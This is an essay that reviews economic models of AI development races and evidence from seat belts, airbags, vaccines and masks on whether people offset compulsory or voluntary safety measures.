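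*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that making the riskiest versions safer will do less good than expected, or even do harm, when competitors have been holding back from using them. The draft paper gives a numerical example in which enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. Neither state uses the most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below 20 percent, both would use it if the state behind caught up, and below 17 percent, they use it at every stage of the race. The chance that the race ends in disaster jumps at each of these thresholds, then falls as safety improves further.

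Higher enmity makes such improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already using the most dangerous version they have. Trammell reached the same conclusion for a single lab, because only a developer that is holding back can become less cautious. Two companies competing for customers presumably fear each other's success less than hostile states do. If so, under the model, they would have more room to offset safety improvements, provided they fear a disaster as much as the states do. Companies may fear it less.

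Gan models how much of a safety improvement racing companies would offset. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and all of them would suffer in a catastrophe. Each lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on stronger models and 5 percent in safety research. Gan assumes a 75 percent starting chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

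In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would react by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

A rule that makes every lab spend more on safety has a similar effect.

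| Required safety share | Research share the labs choose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 68 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 54 percent |

In the last row, the labs put all their remaining computing power into research, leaving none for customers. The rule still helps a good deal, so the labs in this model offset only part of its benefit.

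Gan does not compare this rule with a safeguard that one lab adopts by choice, but the model's equations allow a rough comparison. Each lab sets its speed by weighing the danger its own research adds against the benefits of finishing sooner. More safety research lowers that danger by the same amount whether or not a law requires it. With Gan's starting figures, a small change in one lab's lead hardly affects how much any lab gains from further speed. A lab that doubled its safety share on its own would therefore speed up about as much as it does when all three must double theirs, and its rivals would carry on as before. The lab would offset about the same proportion of the safety gain, but overall risk would fall only about a third as much, because the other two labs would be no safer.

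The model can't be used to explain why a lab would need a law to make it spend more on safety. Real labs depend on revenue from customers, but the model's labs earn none, so if they could choose, they would move all the computing power they use for customers into safety research. The 75 percent starting figure also matters, because labs in a much less dangerous race would have less reason to slow down.

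### One firm's caution or a rule for all

Gan's model gives a different result for limits on speed. If one of the three labs almost stops research on stronger AI, its rivals slow down too, from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If a rule holds all three labs to the same limit, the chance falls to 6 percent. One lab's restraint thus achieves about 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

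Gan finds that when one lab shows a small amount of restraint, the others slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work) divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. But if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work.

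The commitment has to be convincing, and rivals know that a company can lift a limit it has set for itself. A law could make the commitment believable even if it covered only some of the competitors, as a national law does in a worldwide race. The two models can give different predictions about whether the uncovered rivals would then slow down or use the chance to get ahead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when companies would slow down without any law. It was written after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow down so that safety research can catch up. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety has reached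 do both firms risk a disaster, which would end their profits permanently.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for capability to get ahead of safety. α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety for good will last.
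- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is stable, and it is no longer stable for both to race at all times.
- Between these values, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

A law helps most when the hazard is in the middle range, where both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The firm earns 0.3448 if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The loss from slowing down is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the firm race. If a law moved both firms to the slower pace, neither would gain by speeding up, so the law might need little enforcement. If the hazard were lower, both would want to break the law from the first day.

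Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier in this model, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety when it advances almost as fast as they can. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety. When *g* is 0.5, the firms can only race. At 0.8 they could either race or keep pace, and at 0.9 keeping pace is stable but constant racing is not.

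Yet firms that keep pace also offset completely. They turn every advance in safety into an equal advance in capability and end up exactly as safe as before. This does no harm in the model because capability up to the safety level carries no risk. If the true safe level were lower than the firms believed, each advance would put them all in greater danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances by itself, so neither firm can choose whether to adopt a safeguard. The model therefore applies more to rules about speed than to rules about testing or filters. Gan makes a related point about the White House accord of September 2026, arguing that writing its controls and audits into law would make them compulsory, but each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

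A safeguard that slows only the firm that adopts it could also make that firm the one that takes risks. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the most reckless competitor is often a state that has fallen behind but badly wants to win and still has a reasonable chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory race with human players. A common rule avoids this danger if it slows everyone equally, though a fixed amount of testing may well delay a small company more than a large one.

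### What rivals can see

Restraint also depends on whether companies can observe each other. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by hiding each firm's progress for a fixed time. In the middle range of hazard, the firms keep pace with safety only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets one firm build a large lead before the other can respond. A law that made companies report their internal models could therefore slow a race even if it required no safeguards.

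Public information about rivals' capabilities could also speed up a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that learn how capable their rivals are. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. Public information makes the race less dangerous overall, except where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

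It is unclear how much a small lead matters in the frontier AI industry. Customers can switch to a better model a few months later, which suggests that small leads don't matter much. But if AI systems start to do most of the research on their successors, a lead of a few months could become decisive. Close rivals would then learn from mandatory capability disclosures exactly when to cut corners.

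## Road data on compulsory and freely bought safety devices

Drivers have had some safety devices because the law required them and have bought others by choice, and governments have counted road deaths throughout. AI safeguards have no comparable record. The road data give some idea of how much people offset the benefits of safety devices in each case, although researchers disagree about both cases.

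### The first American car-safety rules

Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the equipment that the federal rules required. Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses offset nearly all of this reduction, and also found more non-fatal accidents.

Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review that, to reach this result, his research assistant statistically estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared that number with actual deaths. For example, if 100 people died in a year with the rules in force, the rules would appear useless if the model predicted 100 deaths without them, but as effective as the engineers expected if it predicted 120. The finding therefore depends on whether a model based on earlier years can predict deaths to within a few percent.

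*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his two main methods gave conflicting results. Robertson argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed the standards were effective.

Later re-estimates found much less offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or none. Both results conflict with Peltzman's claim that the offset was complete, but Crandall and Graham's result is compatible with Peltzman's milder statement in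 his monograph that the evidence is broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

The rules are also a poor test of what happens when people must use a device they don't want. They required cars to have belts but did not require anyone to fasten them, and as late as 1985 only 19 percent of Americans wore one, according to Maheshri and Winston. A driver who doesn't wear a belt gets no protection from it and so has nothing to offset. The collapsible steering column and the dual brakes, however, worked whether or not the driver cared about them.

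### Laws that made drivers wear belts

Later laws required drivers themselves to wear belts. When the Canadian province of Newfoundland introduced one, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 16 to 77 percent. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, compared driving there before and after the law with driving in Nova Scotia, where no such law applied and belt use did not change. They looked at speed, following distance, the gaps drivers accepted when turning and responses to yellow lights.

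The only change in Newfoundland relative to Nova Scotia was that drivers slowed down on four-lane expressways. This is good evidence because it concerns driving itself rather than deaths, and people can drive a good deal faster before the extra deaths show up in statistics. About six in ten drivers had just started wearing a belt, so a change in their behaviour should have shown up in the averages. If each of them had sped up by 5 km/h, the average speed would have risen by about 3 km/h. The comparison could have missed smaller changes, or changes that took years to develop.

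Results from England were a little less uniform. Eight to nine months after a belt law came into force, drivers there took sharp curves more slowly than they had a year earlier. Women drove faster on straight two-lane roads, but men did not. Speeds on four-lane roads and the gaps between cars stayed the same. This is weak evidence of offsetting, because only one of several measurements showed an increase in risk, and only among women.

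The largest body of data comes from the United States, where every state except New Hampshire passed a belt law between the end of 1984 and 1997. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used the variation in when states passed these laws, and looked at deaths among people in vehicles separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts do not protect the second group, so a rise in their deaths would be a sign of offsetting.

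People wear belts more where driving is dangerous, which distorts estimates of how belt use affects deaths. Cohen and Einav show how large this distortion is. The table gives the percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1 percent.

| What the estimate compares | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly one state with another | +0.11 | +0.16 |
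| Each state with itself over time | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Only changes in belt use that laws brought about | −0.13 | −0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Cohen and Einav find no sign of offsetting when they use only the changes in belt use that laws caused. The first row wrongly implies that belts kill the people wearing them, and Cohen and Einav think the same error explains several earlier reports of offsetting, including some in Garbacz's later work.

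The last figure doesn't rule out some offsetting, because its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.28 percent to a rise of about 0.20 percent. Roughly 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died each year in this period. At the upper end of the margin, a 1 percent increase in belt use would save about 47 occupants and kill about 10 people outside cars. Those deaths would cancel about a fifth of the benefit, far less than the complete offset that Peltzman reported.

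The test also misses risks that drivers impose only on themselves and their passengers. If a belted driver speeds down an empty road at night, any resulting deaths make the belt look less effective. Cohen and Einav found belts less effective than the government assumed. They estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official figure of 5,536. They attribute the gap to the official calculation's use of belt-wearing rates among drivers in fatal accidents, which differ from the rates in roadside counts. Maheshri and Winston believe that estimates from crash tests and accident reports are generally too high because they ignore changes in driving and differences between people who wear belts and people who don't. Offsetting may therefore explain part of the gap, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

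Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 percent where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted. Most versions of the analysis showed no change in deaths outside vehicles, but when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, states that moved from weak to strong enforcement had more deaths among non-occupants in three of four versions. Cohen and Einav had found about 9 percent more such deaths under strongly enforced laws in one version of their analysis, but that increase was no longer statistically significant once the data extended to 2019.

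Some older research found offsetting after belt laws. Cohen and Einav mention two studies in which deaths among people outside cars rose, and one of New Jersey in which accidents became more frequent but less deadly. Winston and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most tests of compulsory safety measures had found offsetting. The newer state comparisons deserve more weight because they separate the law's effect from other changes over time. They suggest that people who buckled up because of a law offset only a small part of the benefit, if any.

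### Airbags while they were still optional

For several years, American car buyers could choose whether to have an airbag. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered airbags because consumers were willing to pay for them, and that consumers became willing to pay more as they heard about other people's experiences. The federal government did not require airbags in new cars until the 1998 model year.

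The airbag study by Winston and colleagues comes from this period. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched the answers to state accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that time, 271 of the drivers switched from a vehicle without an airbag to one with an airbag, and 270 did the same for antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from skidding. Married drivers and those with some college education were more likely to have airbags, which the researchers interpret as a sign of caution. They found no evidence that drivers with the usual marks of recklessness, such as traffic violations, were more inclined than others to buy either device.

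Like airbags, antilock brakes had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, but the numbers are too small to firmly support the conclusion that drivers offset the whole benefit. Of the 646 accidents in the original sample, only 16 caused an evident injury or worse. The best estimate is that airbags reduced such accidents by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 70 percent to a rise of about 30 percent. Winston and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reject partial or complete offsetting, but they also cannot reject zero offsetting.

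Even the best estimate is hard to interpret. Winston and colleagues compare it with a government prediction that airbags would reduce these injuries by as much as 40 percent, which would mean that drivers offset half the benefit. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give the government's predictions as 20 percent for injuries and up to 40 percent for deaths. If the prediction for injuries was 20 percent, drivers offset none of the benefit. Evans (2004), in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, estimates that airbags reduce a driver's risk of death by only 10 percent. A survey of this size would be unlikely to detect a benefit that small even if nobody changed how they drove.

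The study also had to separate the effect of an airbag from the character of its buyer. It relied partly on whether drivers had owned another vehicle with airbags, on the assumption that this affected their choice of car but not their accidents. That assumption is doubtful if careful people keep buying cars with airbags. Maheshri and Winston, two of the three researchers on the airbag study, now argue that drivers' temperament makes nearly every variable of this kind unreliable in studies of individual accidents.

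Some other evidence suggests that drivers offset these devices. Winston and colleagues cite a finding that injury claims rose on car models after they gained airbags, though later researchers suspected that rental cars had distorted the result. Winston and colleagues also cite taxi drivers who followed other cars more closely when their taxis had antilock brakes, but these drivers may not have chosen the brakes.

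### Driver assistance in Texas

Much better data exist for driver-assistance systems, newer devices that can brake automatically, keep a set distance from the car in front, and warn drivers who drift out of their lane or have a vehicle in their blind spot. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) combines records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. Carmakers often introduced these systems on the more expensive versions of a model first, so the researchers could compare the same version of a car before and after it gained the system, while allowing for changes that affected the whole model.

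Vehicles with driver assistance had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11 percent fewer multi-vehicle accidents. They had about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. The effect on fatal multi-vehicle accidents could have been anything from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise.

These figures already include any accidents caused by changes in how people drove, such as looking at their phones more because the car would brake for them. The study therefore rules out a complete offset for most kinds of accident, but it doesn't show how large the offset was. Measuring that would require knowing how many accidents the systems would have prevented if everyone had driven as before. Drivers do not appear to have covered many more miles, although the estimate is imprecise. The benefit was smallest in the first model year with the systems and larger afterwards. One would expect the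 opposite if drivers were steadily learning to rely on the systems, but each year's figure comes from different drivers.

The study is less informative about willing buyers than it seems. No law required the systems, and buyers chose their cars freely, but the method works only if people did not pick the more expensive version just to get driver assistance. Maheshri and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that such versions also come with other features, such as better upholstery, and that the kinds of people who bought them changed little when the systems arrived. If they are right, many of these drivers were not especially eager for driver assistance and got it because it came with a car they wanted for other reasons.

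### Comparing the two groups

The table also includes a case from motor racing. Pope and Tollison (2010), whom Henderson quotes on Econlib, studied what happened when NASCAR, the American stock-car series, required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased.

| Device | How drivers came to have it | Evidence of offsetting |
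|---|---|---|
| Equipment in US cars, 1960s | Required in every new car | Complete according to Peltzman, partial or slight in later estimates |
| Seat belts, Newfoundland | Law on wearing them | None detected |
| Seat belts, US states | Laws on wearing them | Little, with a few contrary results |
| Head and neck restraints, NASCAR | Rule of the sport | More accidents, far fewer serious injuries |
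| Airbags and antilock brakes, Washington State | Came with cars that people chose, often for safety | Possibly complete, but the sample is too small to tell |
| Driver assistance, Texas | Came with cars that people chose, often for other reasons | Unknown, but too small to cancel the benefit |

If unwilling users had more excess protection to trade for riskier driving, offsetting should be greater for compulsory devices than for chosen ones. Without Peltzman's disputed estimate and the racing drivers, the table suggests the opposite. Drivers required by law to wear seat belts hardly changed their behaviour, while those who bought airbags may have offset the whole benefit.

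Cohen and Einav found no significant change in deaths outside cars and inferred that drivers were not offsetting, while Winston and colleagues found no significant change in accidents and inferred that drivers were fully offsetting. Because the two studies read the same kind of evidence in opposite ways, the difference between their conclusions should not be treated as a finding about compulsion. Less data makes a non-significant result more likely, and so makes either inference easier to reach. The belt studies cover whole states over many years and can detect a change of a few percent in occupants' deaths, whereas the airbag study could have missed a reduction of 40 percent.

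Drivers also notice some devices more than others. Evans calculates that, at 2002 rates, one American driver was killed for about every 7,000 years of driving at 25,000 kilometres a year. Most people never feel this risk, so a belt that reduces it may not change how they drive. But they notice antilock brakes and lane warnings on ordinary trips. This could explain why a taxi driver follows more closely with better brakes, although it wouldn't explain a large response to airbags, which are as easy to forget as belts.

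State law already required the Washington drivers to wear seat belts, so the study measured how they responded to a second layer of protection. Someone who has offset little of the first layer might respond differently to the second. The Newfoundland drivers had mostly been going without belts, so comparing the two groups can't separate this possible difference from the effect of choice.

The NASCAR result shows that people can offset a compulsory device when they have a strong reason to. Driving more aggressively can win a race, whereas it saves a commuter a few minutes. The rule also gave every competitor the same protection, so a driver who stayed as cautious as before risked losing places to rivals who became less cautious. AI developers' position is more like the racing driver's than the commuter's. Even so, the racing drivers kept most of the added safety, though unlike developers,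 they were the main people at risk.

### Who refuses to wear a belt

People who don't wear seat belts tend to take other risks. Maheshri and Winston cite American data showing that belt wearers are less likely to speed or drive while impaired. In *Self-reported safety belt use among emergency department patients in Boston, Massachusetts*, patients who had recently driven after drinking were less likely to wear belts.

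This makes it easy to see offsetting where there is none. Suppose 20 of every 100 drivers choose to wear belts and have accidents at a rate of 2 per 100 drivers a year, while the other 80 don't wear belts and have 5 per 100. A law then persuades 60 of the 80 to wear belts, and nobody drives any differently. The accident rate among belted drivers rises from 2 to 4.25 per 100, which looks like belts made people drive less carefully, even though the accident rate among all drivers stays the same.

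The same thing could happen with AI safety frameworks. If careful companies published them first and a law then requires less careful companies to publish them too, the average safety record of companies with a framework will get worse even if no company takes more risk. A fair comparison would follow each company over time, as Cohen and Einav did with states.

Belt laws also change the behavior of only some reluctant drivers. By 1995, 49 states had belt laws, but about a third of Americans still did not wear belts. Studies of these laws therefore mostly describe people who were willing to obey, not the most determined refusers. The refusers' reasons may also differ from those of people who comply. Drivers who broke Kuwait's belt law gave reasons that included discomfort, a belief that belts are useless and confidence in their own driving, according to *Prevalence of and factors associated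 with self-reported noncompliance with mandatory seatbelt-use law*.

Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory seat belt laws* (2008) offers some evidence on risky drivers who did comply. It quotes Carpenter and Stehr, who studied high-school-age Americans and found that belt laws had larger effects on those most likely to have accidents, such as drinkers, and reduced traffic deaths among young people by 8 percent. If these new wearers had offset the whole benefit, deaths should not have fallen.

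The figures for all ages are harder to interpret. If the last people to buckle up are the most dangerous drivers, getting them to wear seat belts should save the most lives. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it. Late adopters may have offset more of their protection than earlier ones, they may not have been much more dangerous, or state averages may be too crude to show the difference.

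### Following one device from choice to law

A better test of compulsion would follow a single device from when it was optional to when it was required. Airbags made this change in the 1990s, but they would have been a weak test. Carmakers were already fitting them steadily, so by 1998 relatively few buyers got an airbag only because of the requirement.

Researchers could also use records like those from Texas to study automatic emergency braking, which a federal rule requires carmakers to fit to all new cars and light trucks by the autumn of 2029. They could compare the drivers who get it then with those who got it earlier. But the rule also requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians at night, and Maheshri and colleagues report that no system now on sale meets all the requirements. The drivers who get the brakes by law will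 therefore have better ones than those who chose them, and may drive differently for that reason alone.

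## Experiments that impose a safety measure or let people choose it

If an experimenter randomly assigns some drivers to wear seat belts and others to go without, the two groups will have much the same temperament on average. This removes the selection problem in comparisons of drivers on the road. A belt law is a less controlled test because it comes with police checks and publicity, and each driver still decides whether to obey it.

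Randomly assigning a safety device shows how people respond to a measure they did not choose. To test whether compulsion itself matters, an experimenter has to assign the policy instead, requiring one group to adopt the measure and letting another refuse it. Researchers have assigned the device in driving studies and the policy in studies of work and vaccination.

### Drivers told to wear a belt

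In *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, Streff (1986) had 56 psychology students drive a go-kart around an oval clay track about 330 feet long. Each student drove two sets of 15 laps and was randomly assigned to wear a belt in both sets, in neither, only in the first or only in the second. The students were told that this was not a contest and were asked to drive at a quick but comfortable speed. Average lap times ranged from 15 to 24 seconds, which is a speed of roughly 9 to 15 miles an hour.

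Belted students drove no faster than unbelted ones in either set. Everyone got faster with practice, but students who put on a belt for the second set improved more than those who wore one in both sets. Streff's analysis tables imply a difference of about 4 percentage points in lap-time improvement.

Streff suggests that people notice a belt's protection only when they can compare driving with it and without it. In the first set, belted students rated their safety at 5.7 out of 7 and unbelted students at 5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second set, when half the students had just switched between wearing a belt and not wearing one, the ratings were 6.0 and 5.0, a statistically significant difference. If Streff is right, people offset a safeguard when it is new to them, whether the law requires it or they choose it themselves.

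The evidence for this is weak. Students who put on a belt did not speed up significantly more than those who stayed unbelted, which is the fairer comparison because both groups started without one. The students who put on a belt had also been the slowest group in the first set, so they had more room to improve. Students who took their belts off felt less safe but did not slow down. If switching to a belt were enough to make people drive faster, the Newfoundland belt law should have had that effect, but Lund and Zador found no sign of it.

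The bumpy track also kept the go-kart's belt locked, so drivers could feel it holding them, which rarely happens on a paved road. Two-thirds of the students said they had driven fast for fun or excitement. Streff doubted that the effect was strong enough to show up in ordinary traffic.

Streff also recorded which students chose to wear a seat belt on the ten-minute drive to the track. These students drove the go-kart at about the same speed as the others, so there was no sign that voluntary belt wearers were more cautious. But students' speed on the road was almost unrelated to their speed on the track, so the go-kart may be a poor guide to how people usually drive.

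The best people to study are those who would refuse to wear a seat belt if they could. *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (Janssen, 1994) reports a Dutch experiment with such drivers. Habitual non-wearers drove an instrumented car twice along 10 kilometres of freeway, once with a belt and once without, while habitual wearers kept theirs on. Comparing a non-wearer's two trips isolates the effect of the belt, because the driver is the same. The experiment also shows how non-wearers differ from wearers.

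Janssen also promised some drivers a considerable reward for avoiding accidents for a year and then tested everyone again. The reward is a little like making an AI developer liable for harm, since both give people another reason to keep the added safety. But this kind of experiment can't fully reproduce a law, because a driver who agrees to wear a belt for one trip knows he can leave it off afterward.

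### A minimum that someone else sets

Ordering people to do something may also affect how willing they are to do more than the order requires. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with pairs of people. In each pair, an agent chose how much to do for a principal, who could first set a minimum or leave the agent free.

Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Stricter control did not steadily raise or lower the principal's earnings.

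An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that with no minimum, half of the agents would give 30 units and the other half nothing, for an average of 15. A minimum of 5 makes the selfish half give 5, but if the generous half take offence and drop to 15, the average falls to 10. A minimum of 20 raises the average to at least 20, because even offended agents can't give less than that.

This is crowding out rather than offsetting, because the minimum does not protect the agents from anything and so gives them no extra safety to give up. This response also complicates the economist's definition of a binding requirement. A minimum of 5 does not bind someone who already gives 30, yet that person may respond by giving less. Similarly, a developer that tests each model for ten weeks might test for less time after a law requires five.

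In later experiments, the loss of effort depended on the circumstances. When the two sides have informally agreed how much the agent will do, a minimum that both have accepted often does no harm. Under such agreements, effort still fell when the minimum applied only to the agent, but not when a minimum applied to both sides. An AI law could copy this by giving the regulator duties too, such as a deadline for reviewing a developer's test results.

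### One compulsory vaccine and one voluntary one

AI laws require some safeguards and leave others to the developer. Betsch and Böhm (2016) studied a similar situation in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*. They had 297 people play an online game with two vaccination decisions in a row and rewards that depended on the choices. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 randomly chosen participants and voluntary for the other 153. The second was voluntary for everyone.

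Participants who already had a rather negative view of vaccination became angrier when it was compulsory. This led to a 39 percent drop in uptake of the second vaccine, mainly among those participants.

The result is closer to crowding out than to offsetting, because protection against one disease does not make another less dangerous. However, participants refused the second vaccine out of anger, not because the first had made it unnecessary. The AI equivalent would be a developer that runs the tests a law requires but, out of resentment, drops others the law does not mention.

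Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found a similar pattern with real vaccines but imagined policies. In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was on sale, they asked 993 Germans to imagine that vaccination against the disease would be compulsory or voluntary. Participants then rated their anger about the policy and their intention to get a flu shot on scales from 1 to 7. Average anger was 3.4 under the compulsory policy and 2.5 under the voluntary one.

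Opponents and supporters of compulsory vaccination reacted in opposite ways, which can't be seen in these averages. The table shows how much a compulsory policy changed people's intention to get a flu shot by making them more or less angry. Opponents and supporters are people whose attitude to compulsory vaccination was much less or much more favorable than average.

| Attitude to compulsory vaccination | No explanation of the policy | Explanation of why high uptake matters |
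|---|---|---|
| Opponents | −0.85 | −0.70 |
| Supporters | +0.29 | +0.42 |

Supporters became more willing to get a flu shot because the voluntary policy annoyed them. Sprengholz and colleagues assigned the policy at random but could not randomly assign anger, so the figures are less reliable than the experiment's design suggests. People who get angry about health policy may be less willing to get flu shots under any policy. The experiment also measured stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than choices with real consequences.

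American research from the same period suggests the opposite. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* reports surveys and experiments in which participants were more willing to get vaccinated when work, school or travel required it than when they were free to choose. Participants who tend to resist being told what to do responded to the requirement at least as well as the others.

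The two findings are compatible because the American researchers asked about the vaccine that the rule covered, and the German researchers asked about one it didn't. A rule can make people more likely to do what it requires but less willing to do things it doesn't require. In one of the American experiments, people who dislike being told what to do felt less obliged to get vaccinated when the vaccine was compulsory. A company that reacted the same way to a safety law might meet every requirement while caring less about the law's purpose.

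Some people instead respond to a compulsory measure by trying to avoid it. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which angrier participants were more inclined to avoid the COVID-19 vaccine, particularly when it was compulsory, and more likely to act against a compulsory policy, for instance through activism.

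### Masks by order and by choice

Masks provide a more direct test of offsetting, because people who feel safer wearing one might stand closer to others or go out more often. Germany made masks compulsory in shops and on public transport in spring 2020. Betsch and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 adults over this period and found that the rule increased mask wearing even though people only moderately approved of it (*Social and behavioral consequences of mask policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020).

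According to a summary from the University of Washington (2020), people who said they wore masks were also more likely to report washing their hands, avoiding handshakes and keeping their distance. Offsetting would produce the opposite pattern, but this is weak evidence against it because cautious people may do all of these things.

Betsch and colleagues also ran an experiment with 925 participants that compared mandatory and voluntary mask policies. It indicated that a voluntary policy would probably leave too few people wearing masks, would seem less fair and could increase stigma. This result concerns how many people adopt a measure and whether they feel that others are leaving the work to them. It does not show offsetting or crowding out. A developer that pays for safeguards while its rivals do not might also feel that the work is being left to it.

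US states and counties ordered people to wear masks on different dates, which allowed a larger test outside the laboratory. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from phones and other devices to compare behaviour before and after these orders. After the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants, where the risk of infection was high.

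Here people offset a measure they were required to take, though Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the offsetting was large enough to cancel the benefit of the masks. Some of it may have been a response to other people's masks, since a mask order makes a shop safer for every customer, while a seat belt protects only its wearer. Similarly, if a failure at any one AI developer could harm the others, a law covering all of them would give each developer more protection than its own safeguards provide, and so more to offset.

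Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers on masks and found no consistent evidence for or against offsetting. They rated only nine of the papers as high quality. Three field experiments come closest to comparing choice with compulsion, because they measured how far people stood from someone in a mask both when masks were voluntary and when they were compulsory:

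- In two of them, people kept a greater distance from someone wearing a mask, and the policy made no difference.
- In the third, men stood closer to someone wearing a mask under both policies, and the effect was slightly larger when masks were compulsory.

The policy in these experiments changed as the pandemic went on, and the experimenters did not assign it, so other things may have changed too. But if compulsion had a large effect on offsetting, at least one of the experiments should have shown it.

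The review also gives reason to be cautious about laboratory evidence. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when the other person wore a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or a greater one. Even the laboratory result may not have been offsetting. One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. Participants kept this usual distance from someone with a mask and stood further away from someone without one. Without that baseline, their extra caution around unmasked people would have looked like reduced caution around masked people.

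Researchers studying AI would face the same difficulty. If developers release models with a new safeguard sooner than models without it, they may be rushing the models that have it or delaying the ones that don't. To tell which, researchers would need a record of how quickly developers released models before the safeguard existed.

### An AI race in the laboratory

The experiment closest to AI development is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026. Its 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payment. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further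 won 100 points.

Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback that wiped out the player's earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Only players who won or tied faced this risk.

The experiment's rules make it possible to calculate what different strategies would earn on average in a nine-round race.

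| Maximum risk | Both players always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against an always-safe rival | Unsafe once against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

The last column shows why not everyone played safe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. A single unsafe choice against a careful rival is enough to win the prize, and in a nine-round race that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

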